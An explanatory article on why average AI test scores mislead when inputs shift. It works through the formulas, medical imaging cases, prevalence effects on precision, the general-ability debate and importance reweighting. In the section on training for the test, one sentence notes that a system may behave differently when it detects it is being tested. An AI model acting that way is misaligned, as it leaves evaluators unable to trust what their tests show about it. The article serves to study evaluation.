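# Why average AI scores stop being representative when inputs change, and how to predict performance on new inputs

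## What an average score depends on

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems judge them largely by test scores. An evaluator collects inputs with known correct answers, runs the system on them, grades the outputs and publishes the average, such as 87 per cent of questions correct. A benchmark is a test given to many systems under the same conditions. The published average is an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises results over many test inputs. People base many decisions on it because it is easy to compute and compare.

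Those decisions concern future inputs. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that declaring a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will perform outside the test. The average supports that prediction only if the test inputs resemble the future ones in relevant ways. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption "Test Data Validity" and lists it as one of six that machine learning evaluations often leave unstated. Because this assumption can fail, researchers have developed ways to re-estimate a score for new inputs and to train a separate model that predicts where a system will succeed.

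### The formula

In Burden's notation, a task, M, is a set of instances, and an instance, μ, is a single input or problem, such as a maze to solve, an X-ray to read or an exam question. Each task has a distribution, p_M, which assigns every instance a probability. When a system, π, attempts an instance, a grader scores the result, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many systems give different outputs on different attempts, so Burden defines a system's per-instance performance, ψ(π, μ), as its expected score on that instance. A system that solves a particular maze in seven out of ten attempts has a ψ of 0.7 on that maze.

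The average is the sum, over all instances, of probability times per-instance performance:

Ψ(π, M) = Σ p_M(μ) · ψ(π, μ)

Where instances vary continuously, Burden writes an integral, which does the same job. Nobody knows p_M or ψ exactly, so the evaluator takes N test instances, estimates ψ on each and computes the plain mean:

Ψ̂(π, M) = (1/N) · Σ ψ̂(π, μᵢ)

The probabilities do not appear in the second formula, but they still affect the result through the make-up of the test set. Each test instance has a weight of 1/N, so if 80 per cent of the questions are easy, they carry 80 per cent of the weight. Whoever assembled the test set therefore set the weights, and Burden complains that many benchmarks were built from whatever data were available.

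The average score therefore changes if there is a change in how often each instance occurs or how well the system does on it. Different combinations of the two can also produce the same average. A system scores 0.70 if it succeeds seven times in ten on every instance, or if it always succeeds on 70 per cent of instances and always fails on the rest. In the second case, a user whose inputs all come from the remaining 30 per cent will see only failures.

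Even when the kinds of input stay the same, a single average can be used to estimate two different things. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be close, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy accounts for chance in which similar questions the benchmark's makers picked, but not for users who ask other kinds of question or the same kinds in different proportions.

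### Training data, test data and data in use

Developers build a system from the training data, and the evaluator computes its score on the test data. The data in use are the inputs that people give the system afterwards. The distribution of a set of data is the kinds of input it contains and their proportions. The test distribution describes the test data, and the distribution in use describes the data in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of two of these sets.

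Whether an average score is representative depends on how closely the test data match the data in use. For example, a translation system might be trained on equal parts news, law and medicine, but tested on a set that is nine-tenths news. A hospital that uses it for patient letters cannot rely on the published average, even though a third of the system's training text was medical. Conversely, if the test contains the same unfamiliar inputs as the eventual use, in the same proportions, the score may be low but will still be representative.

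Distance from the training data also matters because it tends to lower performance on individual inputs. Much of the best evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers can run one model on several hospitals' data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (a patient with the disease) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a four-country comparison of five model designs, reports that AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on populations the models had not trained on. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, where the training images came from two Dutch medical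 centres. One team's model averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in the team's own tests on held-back portions of those images, and 0.771 on a separate development set. Results like these do not fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, since another hospital's images may be harder for any reader, but the practical effect for the hospital is the same.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the inputs in some reference set, so the term is unclear unless that set is named. Burden uses it for inputs unlike the training data. A test can include many inputs that are OOD in this sense, and it can also leave out inputs that resemble the training data.

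Researchers have tended to test models on data that resemble the training data. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 195 papers with evaluations from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 175 tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 tested on any other data, with some papers doing both. Testing on the same distribution is a fair check on whether a learning method has generalised beyond its examples. But matching the test set to the training set doesn't make either more like the data in use, and if both sets came from the same collection effort, they will share its gaps.

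### Kinds of shift, and missing coverage

Statisticians sort shifts by what has changed. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer.

The mix of inputs can change while the correct answer to each input stays the same, which is called covariate shift. This can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner or begins to serve older patients. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of a reasoning benchmark that is 60 per cent algebra, 20 per cent geometry and 20 per cent combinatorics, while users' problems are divided evenly among the three.

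Label shift occurs when the correct answers change in frequency but inputs with a given answer look the same as before. In medicine it is usually called prevalence shift, where prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. The standard example is a model tested on images of which half show disease, then used in a clinic where one in a hundred does.

The relation between input and correct answer can change (concept drift). If a new budget changes the top rate of income tax, last year's correct answer to "What is the top rate of income tax?" becomes wrong. Truong and Koyejo define shifts over the system's responses instead of the correct answers, so they also count an unannounced model update or a new prompt template as concept drift.

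In Burden's formula, a new mix of inputs or a new frequency of answers changes p_M, and concept drift changes ψ. An evaluator can often correct for a new mix by reweighting the test instances, but Truong and Koyejo point out that reweighting old results cannot correct for concept drift, so the evaluator has to test again. The shifts can also be hard to tell apart. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) observes that a change in image characteristics and a change in disease prevalence can affect a model's outputs in similar ways. Software that makes images from different scanners look alike helps when image characteristics have changed but fails when prevalence has changed.

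Missing coverage is a more basic defect. Coverage is the extent to which a test set contains the kinds of input that occur in use, and if a kind is missing entirely, there are no results to reweight. Burden's example is HELM, a large and well-regarded benchmark for language models. In the version Burden examined, the only test of sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) uses English-language film reviews, and both summarisation sets use news articles. A model that summarises news well may also summarise academic papers well, but HELM's results provide little evidence either way. HELM's makers acknowledge many such gaps. No benchmark could close them all, because systems that accept almost any request have far too many possible inputs to test.

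### A worked example

Suppose a company compares two models for an assistant that will answer customers' questions. Its test set contains routine questions (A), questions that need several steps (B) and questions about an unusual type of contract (C). The figures in this example are invented.

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Average on test mix | Average on mix in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 80% | 18% | 2% | | |
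| Share in use | 40% | 40% | 20% | | |
| Accuracy of model 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.892 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy of model 2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.816 |

On the test mix, model 1 averages 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.892 and wins by almost five points. On the mix in use, it averages 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 and loses by almost ten. Neither model has become better or worse at any kind of question. Model 1 leads by 0.10 on A and trails by 0.14 on B and 0.40 on C, but the test set gave A so much weight that the small lead outweighed both deficits. C had so little weight that answering every C question correctly would have raised model 1's test average by only 0.014.

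The company could have foreseen the reversal if it had seen accuracy for each kind of question and had some idea of what its customers would ask, but not from the two averages alone.

Now suppose that a tenth of the customers' questions are of a fourth kind, D, which the test did not include, such as questions in another language. The other nine-tenths keep their 40/40/20 proportions and contribute 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 to model 1's accuracy. Kind D contributes between 0, if the model always fails on it, and 0.1, if it always succeeds. Model 1's accuracy in use is therefore between 0.648 and 0.748. The width of that range equals D's share of use, so adding more test questions of kinds A, B and C would not narrow it.

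For model 2, the same sum gives 0.734 to 0.834. The two ranges overlap slightly, so even the order of the models is no longer certain. But model 1 comes out ahead only if its accuracy on D exceeds model 2's by more than 0.86, a possibility a buyer might reasonably dismiss. Such bounds can settle a choice without any tests on D if D is rare enough and the gap between the models on other inputs is wide enough.

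### Different metrics, different weak points

Accuracy is one of many aggregate metrics, and a shift in inputs can change one metric without affecting another. The clearest example is a change in prevalence, the share of inputs that are positive, for a system that sorts inputs into positive and negative.

Three quantities describe such a system. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positives that it flags. Specificity is the share of negatives that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Sensitivity and specificity each concern one class only, so a change in the balance between the classes does not affect them, as long as the cases within each class stay the same. Precision mixes the classes:

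precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are healthy, so its precision is 0.90. If only 5 per cent have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are healthy. Precision falls to 45 out of 140, or 0.32, which means about two in three flags are false alarms. Accuracy is 0.9 in both groups, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the drop in precision.

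The oesophagus competition showed almost the same drop in precision with real images. On the full test set, in which 3,232 of about 26,400 images showed early cancer, the winning system had a precision of 0.320 at 90 per cent recall, or about two false alarms for each cancer image it correctly flagged. Jaspers and colleagues then resampled the cancer images so that there was one for every hundred healthy images, the ratio they estimated for routine surveillance. Precision fell to 0.035, or more than 27 false alarms for each cancer image correctly flagged. Both results are consistent with a system that flags roughly a quarter of healthy images, whatever the proportion of cancer images.

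The resampling also changed which team ranked first on another of the competition's metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve, even though the models stayed the same. This metric summarises precision across all levels of recall. The winning system had the highest value on the full test set, 0.822, but at the realistic ratio a different team had the highest median, 0.532. That team's lead was uncertain, since each resample held only about 230 cancer images and the team came first in 58 per cent of them.

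Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured such effects more systematically. They trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and scored them first on test sets with equal numbers in each class, then on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy changed by up to 0.18, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 0.46, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true classes, by up to 0.32. AUROC and balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, remained stable.

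AUROC alone doesn't give a buyer enough information, because it measures only how well a system ranks cases, and most uses require a decision. Someone has to set a threshold, a score above which the system raises a flag, and that threshold can misclassify cases even when the ranking is perfect. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any transformation that preserves the order of a system's outputs leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose three cancers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and three healthy cases score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly. If a new scanner shifts the outputs so that each becomes its square root, the order is the same and AUROC is still 1, but two of the three healthy cases now score above 0.5.

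A change in prevalence can make a threshold wrong even if the system gives each case the same score as before. A system is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated on data where half the cases are positive, a case it scores at 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of disease. Where only 5 per cent of cases are positive, Bayes' rule puts the chance for a case with that same score at about 7 per cent. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to data with other prevalences. They also found that only one of 53 published studies using the same data sets mentioned adjusting a model's probabilities for new conditions.

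Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram reader live at 12 British screening sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. AUROC was 0.98, the same as in their earlier study of stored mammograms. But the threshold for recalling women for further examination came from 2016 data, and the new images dated from late 2023 onwards. The system would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. Newer machines were probably part of the cause. In the stored mammograms, the system had recalled 10.9 per cent of women whose images came from a newer model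 of scanner and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on its predecessor. The live AUROC is a rough estimate because it is based on only 73 cancers, but the excess of recalls is too large to be due to chance.

AUROC is also an average, taken over pairs of one positive and one negative case. It therefore stays about the same when only the number of positives changes, but it can shift when the sample contains different kinds of positives or negatives. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested this with deliberately unrepresentative samples. AUROC changed in separate samples that included only women with less dense breasts, only women with denser breasts, or cancers from women aged 55 or under and healthy cases from women over 55. Thresholds set on the age-mismatched sample raised the estimated false-positive rate by 95 to 160 per cent.

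## Why the problem grows as systems and tasks become more general

A program that only plays chess receives one kind of input, so its makers can list what a test should contain, but nobody can write such a list for a language model that accepts almost any request. Burden argues that evaluation therefore becomes harder as systems become more general, and that the difficulty grows much faster than the number of uses.

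### The growth of the task space

Users of a general system can combine tasks however they like. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. A developer may have tested the system on equations, poetry and Latin separately, but not on all three together. The system can fail at the combination even if it can do each task alone, because the metre may leave little room to write out the algebra.

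Burden describes each instance by parameters, such as a maze's width, height and arrangement of walls. These parameters are the dimensions of a task space, and each instance is a point in it. A more general system accepts inputs that vary in more ways, which adds dimensions. The number of test items needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. Machine learning researchers already face it in training, where a system needs examples from across the space, and Burden points out that they face it again in evaluation.

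Suppose that requests differ in ten features, such as language, subject, length and the user's expertise, and that each feature has five levels. That makes 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. A test of 16,000 items can cover at most 16,000 of them, which is under 0.2 per cent.

| Features, each with five levels | Cells | Largest share that 16,000 items can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 100% |
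| 6 | 15,625 | 100% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.16% |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 0.007% |

Even a cell that the test covers may contain only one item, and so only one success or failure. Estimating accuracy within a cell to about ten percentage points takes around 100 items, so doing this for every cell in the ten-feature space would take almost a billion.

These numbers describe the worst case. Many cells are empty in practice because people rarely request those combinations of features. An evaluator who wants only the average over one known distribution of real requests can also ignore the cells. A random sample of 16,000 of those requests estimates the average to within about 0.8 of a percentage point, however many features the requests have. The growth in the number of cells matters when the test requests are distributed differently from real ones, or when a user's requests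 all come from one small region of the space.

The calculation also assumes that a result in one cell tells evaluators nothing about neighbouring cells. If each feature raised or lowered the odds of success independently of the others, evaluators could describe all 9,765,625 cells with 41 numbers, one baseline and four adjustments for each of ten features. Burden, too, thinks evaluators can avoid full coverage if they work out which properties of an instance determine performance. But they have to show that performance varies this regularly, and it may not, even in a narrow task. Burden asks what anyone should conclude about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, if it could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur.

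### A film-review test of a broad ability

HELM's sentiment analysis test shows the effect of thin coverage because it uses only film reviews. HELM improves the test with contrast sets, which are small edits to a review that reverse its verdict. A model that reacts only to words like "brilliant" will miss many of these reversals. Burden describes the resulting test as narrow but very dense, since it examines one small region of the task space closely and leaves the rest of sentiment analysis untested.

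That would be a good test for a program that sorts film reviews. The score can mislead people who treat it as a measure of sentiment analysis in general, because complaints to a bank or posts about a vaccine may express approval and anger differently. Burden imagines a system that can't judge sentiment at all. It identifies the film, looks up the average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It might do quite well on the original reviews, but the contrast sets would expose it, because the edits change a review's verdict without changing the film. The contrast sets would do much less to expose a model that has learned how film critics write but nothing about how bank customers write.

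### Different users and arbitrary weights

Coverage is harder to plan when people use the same system in different ways. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, observe that developers often make generative systems open-ended so that they support many uses. They conclude that benchmarks and leaderboards cannot assure performance in different domains or for different groups of users. A law firm, a school and a software company may all use the same model, each with its own distribution in use. If the provider pooled everyone's requests, the overall mix might not match any single customer's. In the earlier example, model 1 would be right 30 per cent of the time for a customer who asked only about the unusual contracts, whatever the overall mix.

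Makers of broad benchmarks still have to combine unlike tasks into one number. BIG-bench, an early benchmark for general language models, contains more than 200 tasks. If an evaluator gives 200 tasks equal weight, each counts for 0.5 per cent of the average, however many people need it. A 20-point improvement on any one task raises the average by 0.1 points.

Other weightings also involve choices. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that select domains by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to track leading models, but an estate agent learns little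 from the total score. The total could also mislead a software company, because the model with the highest overall score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did badly on software engineering. The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first, as Nguyen (2026) also notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent is a system that works in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fixed set of tasks defines only an agent's initial input. Later inputs depend on chance and on the agent's own decisions, so two agents that start with the same tasks can meet different inputs.

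In an invented example, two coding agents each break the program in 2 per cent of the steps that start with it working. When a step starts with the program broken, the first agent repairs it 18 per cent of the time and the second 6 per cent. Over a long job, the first agent spends 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), or 10 per cent, of its steps on a broken program, and the second spends 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 25 per cent. A test of single steps that used the first agent's mix of working and broken programs would therefore give broken programs too little weight to represent the second agent's work.

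An evaluator can avoid this by treating each starting task as one instance and grading only the final result of the whole job. The formula for the average then applies again. But the score holds only for jobs like those in the test, and a longer job gives the agent more chances to reach states that no test job produced.

### Hidden training data and training for the test

The hospitals in the previous section could tell that their images came from different scanners and patients than the training images. Users of a general language model usually can't make that comparison because they don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, names this as an obstacle to finding out how models handle unusual material in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Full disclosure of the training data would not completely solve the problem, because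 according to Nguyen there is no universally robust way to say when an input is out-of-distribution relative to that data. A high score may therefore come partly from questions that were already in the training data. Evaluators can still compare the test data with the data in use, but they cannot tell how well success on familiar questions will carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Developers also choose their training data with the tests in mind, because good results on public benchmarks bring customers and investment. The best-known abuse is contamination, in which test items enter the training data. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a subtler practice. If a benchmark covers contract law in English, a developer can collect practice material for that task without ever seeing a test question. The model does become better at the task, so the score is accurate for it,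 but the developer could have spent that effort on untested tasks.

Truong and colleagues model this as a game. An evaluator wants good performance on all the tasks that people need, weighted by how relevant each is to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule, and the developer releases whichever model scores best under it. Truong and colleagues prove that if the rule always uses the same published tasks, there are always circumstances in which the released model is worse for society than another the developer could have built. The proof doesn't show how common these circumstances are. If practice on the tested tasks improved performance on every other task equally, the developer's choice would also be best for society.

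The proposed remedy is to draw the test tasks at random after the developer has committed to a model. A developer who cannot predict the tasks has a reason to train for every task that might appear. Under this remedy, the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between what the developer expects the test to contain and what people need. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Since the loss cannot exceed B anyway, the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter, which means the developer already has a fairly good idea of people's needs. The protection also weakens over repeated rounds unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds of task, because scoring on more tasks makes results less noisy but reveals more about how the evaluator chooses them.

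The performance gap between tested and untested tasks is unlikely to be random. If developers concentrate on tested tasks, performance on other inputs will tend to be lower than the published average suggests. Burden compares this to training for "chmess", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a game a few rules away from chess, and then claiming to be good at chess. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

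### The case for a general ability

Generality can also reduce the problem. Fewer inputs will be unlike the training data of a model trained on a large part of what people have written than that of a model trained only on film reviews. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to how much developers can include in training. On this view, users of a broad model will seldom ask for anything far from its training data, even if their requests are far from the test data.

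There is also a lot of evidence that models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's results on mental tests and proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI models' benchmark scores. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If this sum, called the first component, accounts for most of the variation, the whole table of scores can be closely approximated from one number per model.

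Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI's first component accounted for only about half of the variation, but its collection was broader and the analysts had to fill in many missing scores.

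The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this regularity into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The team fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. These were scores the team had used in the fitting, which makes prediction easier.

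Zhu's second test is closer to what a buyer needs, because it predicts scores on benchmarks that were not used to estimate general ability. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. Zhu left out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81 per cent. The idea of a small "capability space" comes from 2024 work on observational scaling laws by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who extracted a few components from many models' benchmark scores and used them to predict other results, including performance on agent tasks.

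These results show that a model's average score on one benchmark is also evidence about how it will perform on others. A model that scores far above another on a dozen varied tests will probably also score higher on a similar thirteenth test.

### From correlated averages to one kind of input

A correlation between benchmarks reflects how models compare with one another, so a user can't rely on it to predict whether one model will succeed on a particular kind of input. Suppose 2 per cent of the items in each of two benchmarks concern unusual contracts, and every model fails all of them. The models' average scores on the two benchmarks can still correlate perfectly. Factor analysis cannot detect the failure either, because it relies on differences between models, and the models do not differ on those items.

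The formula behind the capabilities index has the same limitation. The index gives a model's capability, but predicting its score on a new kind of input also requires the input's difficulty and slope, which someone has to estimate by testing models on the new inputs. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's capability at 2.65. For inputs with a slope of 2, the formula predicts that it will score 79 per cent if the difficulty is 2.0 and 15 per cent if it is 3.5.

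Even where the general factor predicts well, the remaining error can be large enough to change which system a buyer chooses. Zhu's simple average missed held-out scores by about 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is about 7 points, and using three factors instead reduces it only to about 6.5. When Zhu held out one of the four work benchmarks, the other three remained among the predictors. A buyer with a new kind of task might not have scores from such similar benchmarks, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would be a stricter test. Zhu analyzed total scores and did not examine individual questions.

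Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Buyers mostly choose between models of about the same age. If the ordinary correlation across all models is 0.79, and ability varies half as much within a buyer's shortlist, the correlation within the shortlist falls to about 0.54, assuming the scatter stays the same.

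When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation shared across benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expected the first component in observational scaling laws to largely reflect model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. The benchmarks still have substantial variation in common after these adjustments, so release date and size do not fully explain the general factor.

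It is also unclear why the factor exists in the first place. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but performance on untested inputs would differ. A high general score is good evidence that a model can handle an unusual request in a deep world, but weak evidence in a contingent one, where developers may not have done the work that request needs. The harm from training for the test also depends on which world we are in.

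It is unclear which world is closer to the truth, but there are some signs of specialisation. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that separated Anthropic's Claude models from others, though its statistical significance was borderline. The Claude models were relatively strong on agent tasks and weak on vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived, though the later figure comes from only four models.

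The newest comparisons show how much a general score can hide. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Models with high index scores also fell short on Epoch AI's own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, but each averaged only 65 per cent under the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which top the index.

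## Estimating accuracy on new inputs from an existing test set

When a published average doesn't fit a planned use, a buyer can often get a better estimate from existing test results. This takes the system's accuracy on each kind of test item, or its result on every item, and a sample of the inputs that people will send. It helps a great deal to have labels for some of those new inputs, meaning correct answers or grades for the system's outputs, but labels usually cost far more than the inputs themselves.

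### Comparing new inputs with the test

The buyer has to decide which use matters and collect a random sample of inputs from it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper on safety testing, compares two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A clean result on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence about ordinary use without a further assumption linking the two. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. A company worried about attackers would need a sample of attack attempts, and its ordinary customer logs may contain very few.

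The buyer then trains a classifier to tell new inputs from test inputs, using the procedure in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The buyer labels each input by source, trains the classifier on half of the inputs and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two sets are alike, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-back inputs, 500 from each source, an accuracy above about 53 per cent is unlikely to be luck.

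In the earlier example, routine questions (A), questions with several steps (B) and questions about unusual contracts (C) made up 80, 18 and 2 per cent of the test but 40, 40 and 20 per cent of customers' questions. A classifier that recognised the three kinds would label A questions as test questions and B and C questions as customers' questions. It would correctly label 80 per cent of test questions and 60 per cent of customers' questions, or 70 per cent overall.

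Such a result shows that the inputs differ, but not that the system does worse on the new ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and gave it photographs from the opposite range. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in its official training set leaned slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. With text, a classifier may distinguish customers' messages from test questions merely because customers begin with a greeting.

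Even if a classifier can't tell the new inputs from the old test set, the old score may not hold, because the classifier may have had too little data. Across the artificial shifts that Rabanser and colleagues created, this method detected 21 per cent with 100 new inputs and 67 per cent with 10,000. Comparing the tested model's own outputs on old and new inputs worked better, detecting 47 and 79 per cent. The classifier also isn't given the correct answers. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) points out that accuracy can fall sharply even when the change in the inputs is imperceptible, if the rule for labelling them has changed.

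To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as coming from use, and checking the system's accuracy on those. This requires few labels, but these inputs are the most unusual in the sample, so poor accuracy on them is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of average accuracy.

### Reweighting the test results

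If the mix of inputs has changed, the buyer can give each test item a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The estimate is the weighted average of the results:

estimate = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = (frequency in use) / (frequency in the test)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the system succeeded on item i and 0 if it failed. Suppose the company's test had 1,000 questions.

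| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 800 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers by model 1 | 760 | 126 | 6 | 892 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 2.22 | 10 | |
| Questions after weighting | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers after weighting | 380 | 280 | 60 | 720 |

Without running the model again, the company gets an estimate of 720 out of 1,000, or 0.72, which is model 1's true accuracy on the mix in use.

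It pays for this in precision. Each question of kind C now counts ten times, so one more correct answer among those 20 would raise the estimate by a full percentage point. The effective sample size measures the loss. Truong and Koyejo give the formula:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The company's effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 180 × 2.22² + 20 × 10²), or about 324. This means the 1,000 reweighted results are about as informative as 324 questions drawn at random from use. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 4.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the original average. Model 2's lead of 9.6 points has a margin of about 6.7 if the two models' errors are independent, so the company can still be fairly sure that model 2 is better for its customers. A milder shift reduces the effective sample less. On Truong and Koyejo's reasoning benchmark, moving from 60 per cent algebra to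 equal thirds would leave an effective sample of 77 per cent of the original.

Evaluators sometimes cap large weights to make the estimate steadier. If the company capped its weights at 5, the effective sample size would rise to about 510. But the estimate would move to 0.767, nearly five points too high, because the cap halves the weight of the questions on which model 1 is least accurate. Labelling another 180 questions of kind C would be better, because it would cut the margin of error to 3.0 points without distorting the estimate.

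Benchmark makers could make these estimates easier by publishing scores weighted for a few typical uses, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes. Anyone could calculate such a score for MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, by weighting the score for each subject by that subject's share of the questions in a given use.

Often nobody has sorted the inputs into kinds, but the classifier from the previous step can still supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of test and new inputs, and it gives an input a probability p of coming from use, that input's weight is p / (1 − p). Questions of kind C are ten times as common in use as in the test, so a good classifier gives each one a probability of 10/11, and its weight is (10/11) / (1/11) = 10. The weights are accurate only if the probabilities are. A classifier that relies on greetings to recognize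 new inputs will give large weights to test questions that happen to contain one.

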